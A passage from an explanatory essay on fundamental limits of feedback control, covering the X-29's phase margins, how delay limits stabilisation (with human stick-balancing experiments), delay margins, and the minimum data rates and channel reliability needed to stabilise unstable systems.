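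A peak of S sets only a minimum for the phase margin, so Stein checked the result. He rounded the corners of his curve so that a real controller could produce it, adjusted its height to satisfy Bode's integral, and calculated L as 1/S − 1. The best phase margin he found was 35 degrees. He did this without designing a controller, using the divergence rate, the available bandwidth and the frequency up to which the aircraft had to perform well. Meanwhile, several design teams had been searching for a controller that met the specification. Stein recalled, in a lecture passage that Grauer quotes, that they argued for years about what the other teams were doing wrong.

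The X-29 flew because it received special relief from the specification. *Dynamic stability and handling qualities tests* (Gera and Bosworth, 1987) described how NASA checked the aircraft's stability during the early flights. Engineers on the ground calculated the loop gain from data radioed down by the aircraft. They also worked out how it responded to its pilot by having the pilot move the stick back and forth at a range of frequencies. Two of the measured loop gains, for slightly different controller settings, lay very close to the curve that Stein had derived from the integral. The programme ended in 1992 after 374 test flights without a loss.

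Other programmes have also treated the 45 degrees as negotiable. In AGARD's *Active Control Technology* (1995), a volume from NATO's aerospace research group, Moorhouse and Citurs describe a modified F-15 whose contract set the military margins as goals. Under the contract, these goals might be too strict for some parts of the system and too lenient for others, and the team took this as an instruction to validate or change them. A margin of 35 degrees leaves less room for surprises, but the aircraft can still be flown.

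### What a closer look changed

Grauer repeated the analysis with detailed models of the X-29 and its controllers, and also arrived at 40 radians per second, though in a different way. He found that the computers were fast enough and that the limit came mainly from the actuators. In a model of the backup controller, the actuators, airframe and basic control law had an available bandwidth of about 25 radians per second. The sensor and the filters that keep the controller from exciting the airframe's bending lowered it to 16. A lead filter, which responds to how quickly a signal is changing so that its output leads the signal, raised it to about 40.

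So the control law can increase the available bandwidth, which Stein had attributed to the hardware alone. However, a lead filter also amplifies fast sensor noise. Bernhardsson and Åström calculate that a simple (second-order) filter that advances a wave by 90 degrees amplifies very fast signals 34 times as much as slow ones. Because the bandwidth depends on the control law, it is also hard to estimate before that law exists. Grauer thinks that an engineer at that stage should probably have used the actuators' 20 radians per second. Stein's formula then gives a peak of 3.0, which would have been too pessimistic.

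Grauer's other aircraft, NASA's quiet supersonic X-59, shows that a slower instability is not always easier to handle. The X-59 diverges at up to about 3.1 radians per second, half the X-29's rate. But its airframe also starts to bend at about half the X-29's frequency, at about 33 radians per second compared with about 70 in NASA's records for the X-29 (Stein gave 40). The X-59's designers therefore had about as little room between the instability and the bending. They too had difficulty meeting the standard margins and set lower ones after an engineering analysis. Grauer concludes that Stein's method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to replace detailed models in design.

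### Ten times, or twice?

Stein drew from the X-29 the rule of thumb that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the divergence rate. At that ratio the lowest peak is 1.4 and the phase margin is 43 degrees, so the rule comes close to the military requirement. The X-29's ratio was 6.7.

Bernhardsson and Åström ask for much less, a crossover of at least twice the divergence rate. Most of the gap arises because their rule allows larger peaks, about 2 in both S and T. For a peak of 2, Stein's formula gives a ratio of only 4.5. The rest arises because their rule uses the crossover while Stein's uses the available bandwidth, which is well above the crossover in a real loop.

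The number 2 can be derived from T. S is zero at s = p, where s is again the exponent of a signal, so T is 1 there. Now set a ceiling for T that starts at M and falls in inverse proportion to frequency above some bandwidth w, for example M/(1 + Ms/w). T has no poles in the right half-plane, so if it stays under the ceiling for all pure waves, it also stays under it at s = p. The ceiling must therefore be at least 1 at p, which means

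w/p ≥ M/(M − 1).

If T is allowed to peak at 2, the bandwidth must be 2 times the unstable pole. The customary peak of 1.25 raises that ratio to 5, and a peak of 4 lowers it to 1.3. With bandwidth measured this way, the ratio approaches its floor of 1 only as the peak grows without limit, and a loop near that floor would be far too fragile to use. *Limitations of feedback properties imposed by open-loop right half plane poles* also presents the limit as a trade-off among the unstable pole, the peak of T and the bandwidth.

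Grauer's models of the X-29's main digital controller can be used to compare the two rules. The fifth column uses Stein's 40 radians per second in every row.

| Speed | Divergence rate p | Crossover | Crossover/p | 40/p | Peak of S | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.26 | 1.5 rad/s | 4.4 rad/s | 2.9 | 26 | 1.3 | 49° |
| Mach 0.70 | 2.9 rad/s | 8.8 rad/s | 3.1 | 14 | 1.8 | 45° |
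| Mach 0.90 | 5.1 rad/s | 14.3 rad/s | 2.8 | 7.8 | 2.7 | 35° |

The crossover is about three times the divergence rate at every speed, so the loop always satisfies the rule of two. The phase margin still falls by 14 degrees, because the crossover moves up towards the limits of the hardware. Stein's ratio reflects that change, but his formula gives only a lower bound on the peak. The bounds for the three rows are 1.2, 1.35 and 1.6, and the real loop exceeded them by more as the instability grew.

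Both rules become stricter if the plant has more than one instability. In Stein's formula the divergence rates add up in the exponent, so two equal rates need twice the bandwidth of one, and Bernhardsson and Åström raise their ratio from 2 to 4. Plants that first move the wrong way have a zero in the right half-plane, and Bernhardsson and Åström's rule is that the crossover should stay below half of it. Since the crossover should also be above 2p, the zero has to be at least four times p. Their example of a plant that fails this condition is a bicycle steered by its rear wheel, which diverges at about 3 radians per second and has a zero that rises with its speed. Richard Klein at the University of Illinois built several that he called unridable.

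In the X-29 model, the zero is at 26 radians per second, 4.3 times the divergence rate. The peak of S is then at least (26 + 6)/(26 − 6) = 1.6, which corresponds to a phase margin of about 36 degrees. *Fundamental limitations of sensitivity metrics for anomaly impact analysis in LTI systems* (2025) proves that these factors multiply when a linear system that does not change over time has several unstable poles. Stein deliberately left zeros out because the formulas for them still assume infinite bandwidth, and he thought the finite bandwidth of real hardware mattered more. For the X-29, the zero and bandwidth arguments give phase margins within a few degrees of each other.

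Neither rule is a strict limit on what is possible. With Stein's estimate of 12.6 radians per second for a person, the factor of ten would rule out balancing any stick shorter than about 6 metres. People can balance a 1-metre stick at a ratio of 4, although failure in that case only means picking the stick up again.

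## What does a delay in the feedback loop cost?

Stein counted a person's reaction time among the many things that limit bandwidth. Delay makes control worse even if the hardware is otherwise perfect. The deviation keeps growing while a correction is on its way, so the correction is based on a smaller deviation than the one present when it arrives. If the divergence rate is p and the correction delay is d, the deviation grows during the delay by a factor of e^(pd), which equals 2 raised to the number of doubling times in the delay. Most of the limits that delay imposes depend only on the product pd.

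### A late push

The simplest case has one quantity x that diverges at rate p, and a controller that pushes back with k times the deviation it saw a time d ago:

x′(t) = p x(t) − k x(t − d).

Without a delay, any k greater than p works. With a delay, k still has to be greater than p, because a weaker push cannot even hold a constant deviation where it is. But if k is too large, the controller goes on pushing after the deviation has gone, and the swings grow. The limit lies at the gain for which x swings forever as a steady wave, cos(ωt). Putting that wave into the equation and matching terms gives

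p = k cos(ωd) and ω = k sin(ωd).

Write θ for ωd and divide the second equation by the first. The result is tan θ = θ/(pd). Between 0 and 90 degrees, tan θ is always larger than θ, so a solution exists only if pd is less than 1. Every k between p and p/cos θ then stabilises the loop. The range narrows as the delay grows:

| pd | Delay in doubling times | Values of k that work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | p to 15p |
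| 0.25 | 0.36 | p to 5.7p |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | p to 2.5p |
| 0.75 | 1.08 | p to 1.5p |
| 0.9 | 1.30 | p to 1.17p |
| 1 or more | 1.44 or more | none |

No value of k works in the last row because the loop always keeps a growing solution. At k = 0, the equation has the growing solution e^(pt). As k rises, a growing solution can become a decaying one only by passing through a steady wave or a constant. The direction of the change depends on the sign of ω²d + p(pd − 1). If pd is greater than 1, this is positive, so solutions can only pass from decaying to growing. The borderline case pd = 1 also fails. So if a quantity drifts at a rate of p = 0.1 per month, a controller of this kind has to act in less than ten months, however hard it can push.

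Balancing a stick is slightly different because the controller has to respond to how fast the stick is tipping as well as how far it leans. *Virtual stick balancing* (Kovacs, Milton and Insperger, 2019) gives the shortest uniform stick that such a controller can balance as (3/4)gd². This means pd must be below 1.41, so the delay must be shorter than about two doubling times.

### A bound for every linear controller

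More elaborate controllers can stabilise the plant at longer delays, but all linear controllers that don't change over time face a limit on how well they can do it. The limit is on T, which measures how strongly measurement errors reach the controlled quantity.

A delay multiplies the loop gain L by e^(−sd), and T = L/(1 + L) inherits that factor. So we can write T(s) = e^(−sd) T₀(s). For a pure wave, the delay changes the timing but not the size, so T₀ and T have the same size at every frequency. At s = p, T equals 1, because L is infinite there, and T₀(p) is therefore e^(pd). T₀ has no poles in the right half-plane, since the loop is stable. The size of such a function inside the right half-plane cannot exceed its peak over the pure waves at the edge. Hence

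peak of |T| ≥ e^(pd).

Leong and Doyle give this proof in their paper on stick balancing. The bound doubles with every doubling time of delay. To keep the peak of T at or below 2, a designer can allow a delay of at most one doubling time. For the customary peak of 1.25, the limit is about a third of a doubling time. For the X-29, which diverged at up to 6 radians per second, that is 0.037 seconds for the sensors, computers and actuators together.

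Leong and Doyle also derive a bound on the average of ln|T|. When frequencies are weighted by p/(p² + ω²), which counts low frequencies more than high ones, the average is at least pd. T therefore has its own waterbed effect, but only when the plant is unstable, because a designer can leave a stable plant alone, which makes T zero. In their model of a person balancing a stick, T peaks at one to two cycles per second, which is about the frequency at which real sticks sway. They conclude that larger swaying is unavoidable when the task gets harder.

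The table applies the bound to sticks with all their mass at the top. Leong and Doyle take 0.3 seconds as a typical delay for a person balancing by eye, and consider 0.2 seconds probably unrealistically fast.

| Length of stick | Doubling times in 0.3 s | Lowest peak of T, delay 0.2 s | Delay 0.3 s | Delay 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 1 m | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
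| 0.3 m | 2.5 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 17 |
| 0.1 m | 4.3 | 7.2 | 19.5 | 140 |

With the 10-centimetre stick, the feedback loop amplifies the person's errors in judging its position by a factor of at least 19.5 at some frequency. The weight of the stick hardly matters. Leong and Doyle calculate that a 20-kilogram gym bar is about as easy to balance as a light stick of the same length, until the person's arms tire.

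### Looking at the wrong point

People who balance a stick usually watch its tip. The task gets harder if they watch a lower point. When the stick tips to the right while the hand moves left at a certain speed, some point along the stick stays still, and a person who sees only that point can't tell that the stick is falling.

For a stick of length ℓ with its mass at the top, watched at a height h, this invisible fall grows at the rate q = √(g/(ℓ − h)). Mathematically q is a zero in the right half-plane, like the one that limits a rear-steered bicycle, and it raises the bound to

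peak of |T| ≥ e^(pd) · (q + p)/(q − p).

For a 1-metre stick and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the bound rises as the eye moves down:

| Height of the point watched | Extra factor | Lowest peak of T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m (the tip) | 1 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 m | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.75 m | 3 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 m | 5.8 | 15 |
| 0.25 m | 14 | 36 |

Watching the middle of a 1-metre stick is therefore much worse than watching the tip of a 30-centimetre one, for which the bound is 5.6. Leong and Doyle suggest trying this with an extendable pointer while wearing a cap, whose brim keeps the tip out of peripheral vision. They say the effect agrees with published experiments. A badly placed measurement can therefore make control harder than an almost twofold increase in how fast the system diverges.

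### What people can manage

Leong and Doyle argue that the delay in stick balancing comes from vision rather than muscle. In their demonstration, your hand looks blurred if you shake it in front of your eyes while holding your head still, but much sharper if you hold it still and shake your head at the same rate. The same eye muscles move your eyes in both cases, but in the second a fast reflex from the inner ear drives them without waiting for visual feedback.

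Kovacs and colleagues tested how delay affects the length of the shortest stick a person can balance. Their 27 subjects, mostly students, used a computer mouse to balance a simulated stick on a screen. The stick always looked 23 centimetres tall but fell as a stick of its simulated length would. Subjects passed at a given length if they kept the stick within 20 degrees of vertical for 20 seconds in at least one of five attempts. The program shortened the stick after each pass and lengthened it after each failure until it found the shortest one the subject could balance. The experimenters repeated the test with extra delays of 50 to 300 milliseconds.

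The experimenters also had to measure the existing delay from the subjects and the equipment. Subjects took an average of 227 milliseconds to press a button when a light flashed, and 258 when they had to choose between two buttons. In a third test, the stick vanished from the screen for half a second, and subjects made their main correction about 270 milliseconds after it came back. The equipment added another 122 milliseconds, including 64 from the screen and 50 from the filter that smoothed the mouse signal. Less smoothing would have shortened the delay but made the signal noisier.

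The length of the shortest stick grew roughly with the square of the total delay. For 21 of the 27 subjects, a curve of that form explained more than 85 percent of the variation. The theory predicts this if difficulty depends only on pd, because p is proportional to 1/√ℓ, so the length must grow with the square of the delay to keep pd constant.

Everyone needed a longer stick than the minimum of (3/4)gd². At the minimum, the person's responses have to be exactly the right strength, and a longer stick leaves room for error. If the response to the stick's angle may be off by 10 percent in either direction, the shortest stick a person can balance is 2.4 times the minimum. Kovacs and colleagues estimated from the lengths that the average subject's responses were off by at most 14 percent if the errors were only in the response to the angle, or 40 percent if they were only in the response to how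 fast the angle was changing. An error of 14 percent corresponds to a pd of about 0.85, so these beginners lost control at a delay of about 1.2 doubling times. In the model, a perfect controller can handle a delay of up to two doubling times.

*Instability and Information* (2015), which reviews experiments with real sticks balanced on a fingertip, reports that beginners kept a 56-centimetre stick up for 14 seconds on average, and for more than 100 seconds on the third day of practice, though even a stick of this length always falls eventually. The times were far shorter with a 25-centimetre stick. The formula of Kovacs and colleagues puts the longest workable delay at 0.28 seconds for the longer stick and 0.18 seconds for the shorter one. Their subjects' reaction times are just below the first figure and well above the second.

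*A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research* (Jex, McDonnell and Phatak, 1966) describes a measuring instrument based on the same effect. An operator watched a display on which an error grew by itself, and steered against it while the equipment automatically raised the growth rate until the operator lost control. The rate at that moment is called the critical instability. The display followed an equation of the same form as x′ = px plus a push, so an operator who responds in proportion to the error, with an effective delay d, can keep control until p reaches about 1/d. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, that is 5 radians per second.

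Jex and colleagues checked the assumptions behind this reasoning by measuring how their operators responded. They found that the task constrained people as intended, and that the critical instability depended mainly on the operator's effective delay.

The X-29's pitch behaved more like a stick than like this display, so its limit is pd = 1.41. With p at 6 radians per second, the longest allowable delay is 0.24 seconds, about as long as the students took to press a button when a light came on.

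### Predicting the present

All these controllers respond to the deviation as it was. A predictor works out what the deviation must be now. It needs the old measurement, a model of the plant, and a record of the corrections it has issued since that measurement. If u is the correction, then

x(t) = e^(pd) x(t − d) + ∫ e^(p(t − r)) u(r) dr, with r running from t − d to t.

The first term is what the old deviation would have become by now without correction, and the second adds the effect of the recent corrections. If the controller pushes with k times the predicted x, the equation becomes x′ = (p − k)x. The delay no longer appears, so any k greater than p stabilises the plant at any delay. *Pole balancing on the fingertip*, a study that uses machine learning to forecast when a stick will fall, models human balancing in this way. In its model, the force on the hand depends on the delayed position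 and speed of the stick and the hand, and on a weighted sum of the forces the person applied during the delay.

There is good reason to think that people predict. When the stick vanished in the experiment by Kovacs and colleagues, some subjects corrected it before it came back, despite instructions not to. It is harder to tell how much ordinary balancing depends on prediction. A person can balance a 90-centimetre stick without prediction as long as the delay is under 0.35 seconds, so success with such a stick doesn't show that the person is predicting. In *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track*, Nagy, Milton and Insperger (2023) therefore compared the detailed swaying of such a stick with simulations of control with and without prediction. Six of their subjects had practised for many days, and 25 had only one day's experience. Even without a predictor, the simulated controller needed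 an internal model of the stick.

Prediction doesn't remove the bound on T. The formula multiplies the old measurement by e^(pd), so any error in that measurement grows by the same factor. For this predictor, the peak of T is e^(pd) · k/(k − p). A stronger push (a larger k) brings the peak closer to e^(pd) but never below it.

A predictor also cannot know about disturbances that have struck since the last measurement it received. A gust that hits now will have grown by e^(pd) before any correction for it can take effect. Under a steady stream of random disturbances, the variance of x is therefore at least (e^(2pd) − 1)/(2p) for each unit of disturbance strength. If pd rises from 1 to 2, the typical deviation nearly triples. This minimum applies even to nonlinear controllers and controllers that learn, because it depends only on the controller being unable to act on information it has not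 yet received.

### Why the model has to be accurate

The predicted deviation is often a small difference between two large numbers. With a delay of five doubling times, the predictor multiplies the old deviation by 32, then subtracts almost all of the result to account for its own corrections. An error of a few percent in either number can be as large as the predicted deviation.

Suppose the real plant responds to each push a little more weakly than the model assumes. The loop becomes unstable once the shortfall exceeds (1 − p/k)e^(−pd). Even with a very large k, the predictor can tolerate only this much:

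| Delay in doubling times | Growth during the delay | Largest tolerable shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 50% |
| 2 | 4 times | 25% |
| 3 | 8 times | 12.5% |
| 5 | 32 times | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 0.1% |

Each further doubling time of delay halves the model error that the loop can tolerate. A different predictor design does not change this trend. For any linear controller that doesn't change over time, T has a peak of at least e^(pd), so some model error of relative size e^(−pd) or less would make the loop unstable. Because the delay prevents early correction of mistakes, the controller has to rely on an accurate model. An error of 3 percent may be achievable for a mechanical system that engineers can measure on a test bench. For a plant that nobody understands well, or one that changes while the controller is running, the practical limit is a delay of a few doubling times at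 most.

### Delays that nobody knows exactly

A predictor also needs the value of the delay. In many systems the delay varies, for example with network load or image-processing time. Engineers then want a single controller that keeps the plant stable for every delay from zero up to some maximum. The plant's delay margin is the largest maximum that any such controller can achieve.

For a long time nobody knew whether the delay margin had a limit, and a book of open problems in control theory listed the question. *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* (Middleton and Miller, 2007) proved that, for linear controllers that don't change over time (linear time-invariant, or LTI), the margin is finite whenever the plant has an unstable pole other than zero. For one real unstable pole p, it is at most 2/p, or about 2.9 doubling times.

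Their proof replaces the delay with the simpler factor (c − s)/(c + s), which, like a delay, makes every pure wave late without changing its size. If c is very large, the lateness is negligible and the loop is stable. When c is reduced to p, the factor is zero at s = p and cancels the unstable pole, so the controller can no longer detect the instability and cannot stabilise it. At some c between those values, the loop must therefore begin to oscillate at some frequency ω. The factor makes that wave late by 2 arctan(ω/c)/ω seconds, which is less than 2/c and therefore less than 2/p. A real delay of the same length would have the same effect on the wave, so for every controller, some delay shorter than 2/p destabilises the loop.

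If the plant has one real unstable pole and no zeros in the right half-plane, controllers can get as close to 2/p as one likes, but they are hardly usable. One loop gain that comes close is

L(s) = 1.00011 (s + p)/((s − p)(1 + 0.05 s/p)).

The controller tolerates any delay up to 1.9/p. For a constant disturbance, however, the loop gain L is −1.00011, which is so close to −1 that the sensitivity S is about 9,000. Middleton and Miller warn that the controller in their proof may have poor sensitivity and small margins, and say they don't intend it for practical use.

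Zeros in the right half-plane reduce the delay margin further. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) gives the limit as 2/p − 2/z for a plant with a pole p and a larger zero z. In one of its examples, with p = 0.108 and z = 10, the zero lowers the limit only from 18.5 to 18.3. A zero at twice the divergence rate p halves the limit. Balancing a 1-metre stick while watching a point three-quarters of the way up produces a zero of exactly that size, which lowers the limit from 0.64 seconds to 0.32 seconds, about a typical human reaction time.

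The limit has a different form for an instability that oscillates as it grows. For an oscillation that neither grows nor shrinks, the limit is one full period. When Ringh and colleagues wrote, nobody had an exact formula for systems with two or more real unstable poles. They and others had only calculated lower and upper bounds for the margin, and these generally did not match.

### Controllers that change over time

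The proof of the 2/p limit assumes a time-invariant controller. A time-invariant linear loop returns a wave of one frequency as a wave of the same frequency, which let Middleton and Miller match the delay to a simpler factor at a single frequency. A controller whose settings vary over time mixes frequencies, so the argument no longer applies. *Use of time-varying control to achieve an arbitrarily large delay margin* (Miller and Davison, 2002) shows that a linear controller of this kind can make the delay margin as large as desired. Miller and Davison return to the problem in *Stabilization in the Presence of an Uncertain Arbitrarily Large Delay* (2005), where the delay might come from a slow communications link or from long computations of varying length.

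Such a controller may have to know more about the rest of the system. Shujaee and Lehman (1997), in *Vibrational Feedback Control of Time Delay Systems*, designed a periodic controller for plants with a delay. In their example it was more robust than time-invariant controllers when applied correctly, but a delay missing from their model could disrupt it. Miller and Davison's result covers an uncertain delay in a known plant, and guarantees only that deviations eventually die away. A new disturbance still grows by a factor of e^(pd) before the controller can respond, so a loop that tolerates a delay of ten doubling times may be stable at that delay and still let every small disturbance grow about a thousandfold.

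## How much information must reach the controller?

A prompt correction can still miss if the controller knows the deviation only roughly. Sensors round their readings, and the link to the controller can carry only a limited amount of data per second. An unstable system magnifies the rounding error, so the controller constantly needs new information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum number of bits per second that any controller needs to stabilize an unstable system.

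### The counting argument

Let time run in steps, and let the deviation x grow by a factor a in each step:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

Here u is the correction and w is a disturbance no larger than B in either direction. Suppose the controller knows only that x lies in an interval of width ℓ. A message of R bits picks out one of 2^R equal pieces of that interval, so the controller now knows x to within ℓ/2^R. The correction moves the piece without narrowing it, and the growth stretches it to aℓ/2^R. Apart from what the disturbance adds, the uncertainty shrinks only if 2^R is larger than a, so

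R > log₂ a.

No scheme can work with fewer bits per step. After t steps, the controller has received tR bits, so it can choose among at most 2^(tR) sequences of corrections. Each sequence brings x into the target band only if x started within a stretch a^t times narrower than the band. If 2^R is smaller than a, these stretches together cover less and less of the original interval as t grows, and almost every starting point escapes. The argument also holds for nonlinear controllers, even with unlimited computing power.

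If several quantities grow at once, the volume of the uncertain region grows by the product of their growth factors. R must then exceed the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the growth factors larger than 1, because quantities that shrink on their own need no bits.

In *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), Kawan and Yüksel trace the earliest versions of the theorem to Wong and Brockett and to Baillieul. Tatikonda and Mitter proved a more general version, and Nair and Evans extended it to systems with random disturbances. Kawan and Yüksel apply the counting argument to nonlinear systems with random disturbances, where the growth factor differs from place to place, so the number of bits needed depends on where the system spends its time.

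### A state that doubles

Suppose x doubles at each step and the controller gets one bit per step. The bit halves the uncertainty about x, and the growth doubles it again. The disturbance then widens the interval by 2B at every step, so the controller needs more than one bit per step to keep the uncertainty bounded.

Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that the number of different messages the controller must be able to receive is the smallest whole number greater than a. A doubling state therefore needs three possible messages, or 1.58 bits. For any a below 2, two messages are enough, and they only need to tell the controller whether x is positive or negative. If the controller knows that x is no larger than C, it pushes against the sign of x with strength aC/2, which leaves x no larger than aC/2 + B. Repeating this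 brings the limit down to B/(1 − a/2). With M messages, the limit is B/(1 − a/M):

| Possible messages per step | Bits | Largest deviation, a = 1.5 | a = 1.9 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4B | 20B | no limit |
| 3 | 1.58 | 2B | 2.7B | 3B |
| 4 | 2 | 1.6B | 1.9B | 2B |
| 16 | 4 | 1.10B | 1.13B | 1.14B |

Even a controller with an exact measurement of x cannot keep the deviation below B, because it can detect each disturbance only after it happens. Most of the benefit of extra information therefore comes from the first bit or two above the minimum.

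The rule above fails if a disturbance can occasionally be huge. Nair and Evans proved that no fixed way of dividing the range into pieces works then, however many pieces it has, because a disturbance eventually throws x far outside the range. Kostina and colleagues solved this with a single bit per step. After several ordinary steps, the sender (the device that measures x and composes the messages) uses one bit to report whether x is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops pushing and multiplies its assumed range by a large constant at every step until the sender reports that x is inside, and then ordinary control resumes. Their results also cover links with a constant delay and links that lose a small fraction of the messages.

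### An instability of 6 radians per second

In continuous time, the growth factor over τ seconds is e^(pτ). Its logarithm to base 2 is pτ/0.69, so the controller needs more than p/0.69 bits per second, which is one bit per doubling time. For the X-29, with a divergence rate p of 6 radians per second, the threshold is about 8.7 bits per second.

The X-29 took 80 readings a second, so even a sensor that reported only whether the nose was too high or too low would have supplied 80 bits per second, nine times the minimum. A single ordinary 12-bit sensor would have supplied 960. The data-rate theorem is therefore not a practical concern for designers of such aircraft. The theorem assumes that the sender knows the state exactly, that its messages arrive promptly and that the controller can push exactly as hard as it intends. In aircraft, actuators lag and airframes bend, so those assumptions fail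 long before the data rate becomes the limit.

The same holds for slow instabilities. If a quantity drifts from its target at a rate of 0.1 per month, the theorem requires 0.14 bits per month, or one yes-or-no answer every seven months. The answer must be correct, though, and must be about the quantity that is drifting.

### The same sum in Bode's integral

When measurements and corrections come in steps, a wave faster than half a cycle per step produces the same readings as a slower one. Frequencies therefore run only from 0 to π radians per step, and one can take an ordinary average over them. If the loop contains a delay of at least one step, the discrete-time version of Bode's sensitivity integral is

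(1/π) ∫ log₂|S| dω = sum of log₂ of the unstable growth factors, with ω running from 0 to π.

The right-hand side equals the minimum number of bits per step. For a state that doubles each step, the average of log₂|S| is 1, so errors are on average twice as large with feedback as without (averaged on a log scale).

The X-29's growth factor is 1.078 per step at 80 steps per second, so a loop that was accurate at every frequency could have kept S down to 1.08. Stein's formula gives the same number if the available bandwidth is 251 radians per second, the highest frequency that 80 readings a second can represent. At the 40 radians per second that Stein allowed, the formula gives 1.60.

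Martins and Dahleh (2005), in *Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback*, explained why the two sums agree and derived a new limit from the explanation. Their loop sends its measurements through a link that carries at most C bits per step. They showed that the link has to carry information from two independent sources. One is the plant's starting state, which the instability keeps magnifying, and keeping up with it takes the sum of log₂ of the growth factors. The other is the disturbance, since a controller can reduce a disturbance only as far as it knows about it. Only the bits left over after the first task are available for the second. Therefore

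average reduction ≤ C − sum of log₂ of the unstable growth factors,

where the average reduction counts −log₂|S| at the frequencies where S is below 1, and zero elsewhere. S is the same substitute as in the later work with Doyle, so the controller need not be linear.

For example, suppose the state doubles at each step and a designer wants to halve the errors over a quarter of the frequency range. The link must then carry at least 1.25 bits per step, 1 bit to stabilize the state and 0.25 for the error reduction averaged over the full range. Bode's integral also requires an enlargement at the other frequencies that averages 1.25 bits over the full range. If the designer spreads it evenly over those frequencies, S is about 3.2 at each of them. A faster link would not lower that figure, but advance warning of the disturbance would.

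The journal version, *Feedback Control in the Presence of Noisy Channels* (Martins and Dahleh, 2008), describes Bode's limit as a conservation law for randomness, which feedback can move to other times as well as other frequencies.

### Why ordinary capacity is not enough

Real links lose or garble some messages. Shannon defined the capacity of such a link as the highest rate at which messages can get through with an arbitrarily small chance of error, if the receiver can wait long enough. Waiting hardly matters when sending a file, but in a control loop the deviation grows during the wait, so a bit that would have been enough to correct it if used on arrival is no longer enough.

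Sahai and Mitter's *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* gives an example in which control fails even though the link has infinite capacity. The deviation x grows by a factor of 1.5 per step. At each step, the link delivers the exact value of x with probability one half and otherwise delivers nothing. Its capacity is infinite because one exact number can carry any amount of data in its digits. Whenever a value arrives, the controller cancels the deviation, leaving only the latest disturbance.

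Runs of lost messages make the mean square of the deviation grow without limit. The chance of losing i messages in a row is (1/2)^i, and during such a run the square of the deviation grows by a factor of 2.25^i. The product is 1.125^i, so longer runs contribute more to the mean square even though they are rarer. A run of 20 losses happens about once in a million tries, but it multiplies the deviation by 3,325 and its square by 11 million. The average size of the deviation stays bounded, because each loss multiplies the deviation by 1.5, and 1.5 times one half is below 1.

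So whether a link is good enough depends on how strictly one wants to limit large deviations. With a growth factor of 1.5, the average size of the deviation stays bounded if the link loses fewer than 67 percent of messages, its mean square if the link loses fewer than 44 percent, and its mean cube if the link loses fewer than 30 percent.

Watching a system is much easier than controlling it. Sahai and Mitter consider an observer who uses a second link, which also loses half its messages, to follow a system that a controller has already stabilised. The observer's mean squared error stays bounded because a wrong guess about x does not affect x at the next step, whereas a controller's wrong guess does, and the instability then magnifies the mistake.

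Sahai and Mitter therefore propose a stricter measure, called anytime capacity. The receiver keeps revising its estimates of all past messages as new data come in. The link has anytime reliability α if the chance that the estimate of any message more than d steps old is still wrong is at most K·2^(−αd), for some constant K and for every d at once. The anytime capacity at α is the highest rate the link can sustain with that reliability, and it is never higher than the ordinary capacity.

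The reliability a controller needs depends on the growth factor a. A mistake made d steps ago has grown by a factor of a^d, and its square by a^(2d). To keep the mean square bounded, the chance that the mistake remains uncorrected must fall at least as fast as a^(−2d), so α must be at least 2 log₂ a. In the example, that is 1.17. With a loss rate of one half, the chance halves at each step, so α is 1, which is too low.

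Sahai and Mitter prove that control requires a link with anytime reliability by using the controller to send messages. The sender simulates the unstable plant and chooses its disturbances to encode a message, with each bit as one digit of a long number. The controller holds the simulated deviation near zero, so its corrections must almost exactly cancel the disturbances. A receiver at the other end of the link runs a copy of the controller, adds up the corrections while accounting for how much the instability amplifies each one, and reads off the message. The instability has magnified the oldest bits most, so misreading one of them would imply a very large deviation. The controller makes such deviations rare, so old bits are rarely wrong. Any link that is good enough for control can therefore also carry messages with anytime reliability. Sahai and Mitter also prove that a link with slightly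 more than the required anytime capacity is good enough for control if the sender knows enough about what the receiver got.

The second part of Sahai and Mitter's work covers systems with several instabilities, each of which requires its own bit rate and reliability. In their example, one quantity grows by 27 percent per step and another by 3.5 percent, and together they require about 0.39 bits per step. The link loses 40 percent of its bits, so its ordinary capacity is 0.6. But if all the bits wait in one queue and the link resends each until it arrives, it can carry only about 0.38 bits per step reliably enough to keep the mean cube of the faster-growing quantity bounded. Giving that quantity's bits priority solves the problem without a better link.

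Ordinary capacity does mark the boundary for a weaker notion of stability. Yüksel (2012), in *Characterization of Information Channels for Asymptotic Mean Stationarity and Stochastic Stability*, asks only that the system settle into a steady long-run pattern, so that its averages over time converge. He also reviews work with a much stricter aim, which is to keep the deviation within a fixed limit with certainty. For a single unstable quantity, the requirements are:

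| What the deviation must do | What the link must provide |
|---|---|
| Settle into a steady long-run pattern | Ordinary capacity above log₂ a |
| Keep a bounded mean square | Anytime capacity above log₂ a, at α = 2 log₂ a |
| Never exceed a fixed limit | Enough capacity with no errors at all |

The last row is possible only if the disturbances are bounded. A link that loses messages at random always has some chance of a long run of losses, so its error-free capacity is zero.

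### Growth that nobody can predict

So far the controller has known the growth factor. Suppose instead that a changes at random from step to step:

x(t+1) = a(t) x(t) + u(t),

and that the controller sees x exactly but learns a(t) only after it has chosen u(t). Let a(t) have mean μ and variance σ², independently at each step. For a given x, the expected square of the next deviation is

σ²x² + (μx + u)².

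The controller can make the second term zero by choosing u = −μx. It cannot change the first, so the mean square is multiplied by at least σ² at every step. If σ² is above 1, the mean square grows without limit, no matter how quickly the controller computes or how strongly it acts. If disturbances also act on x, the mean square grows even when σ² is exactly 1.

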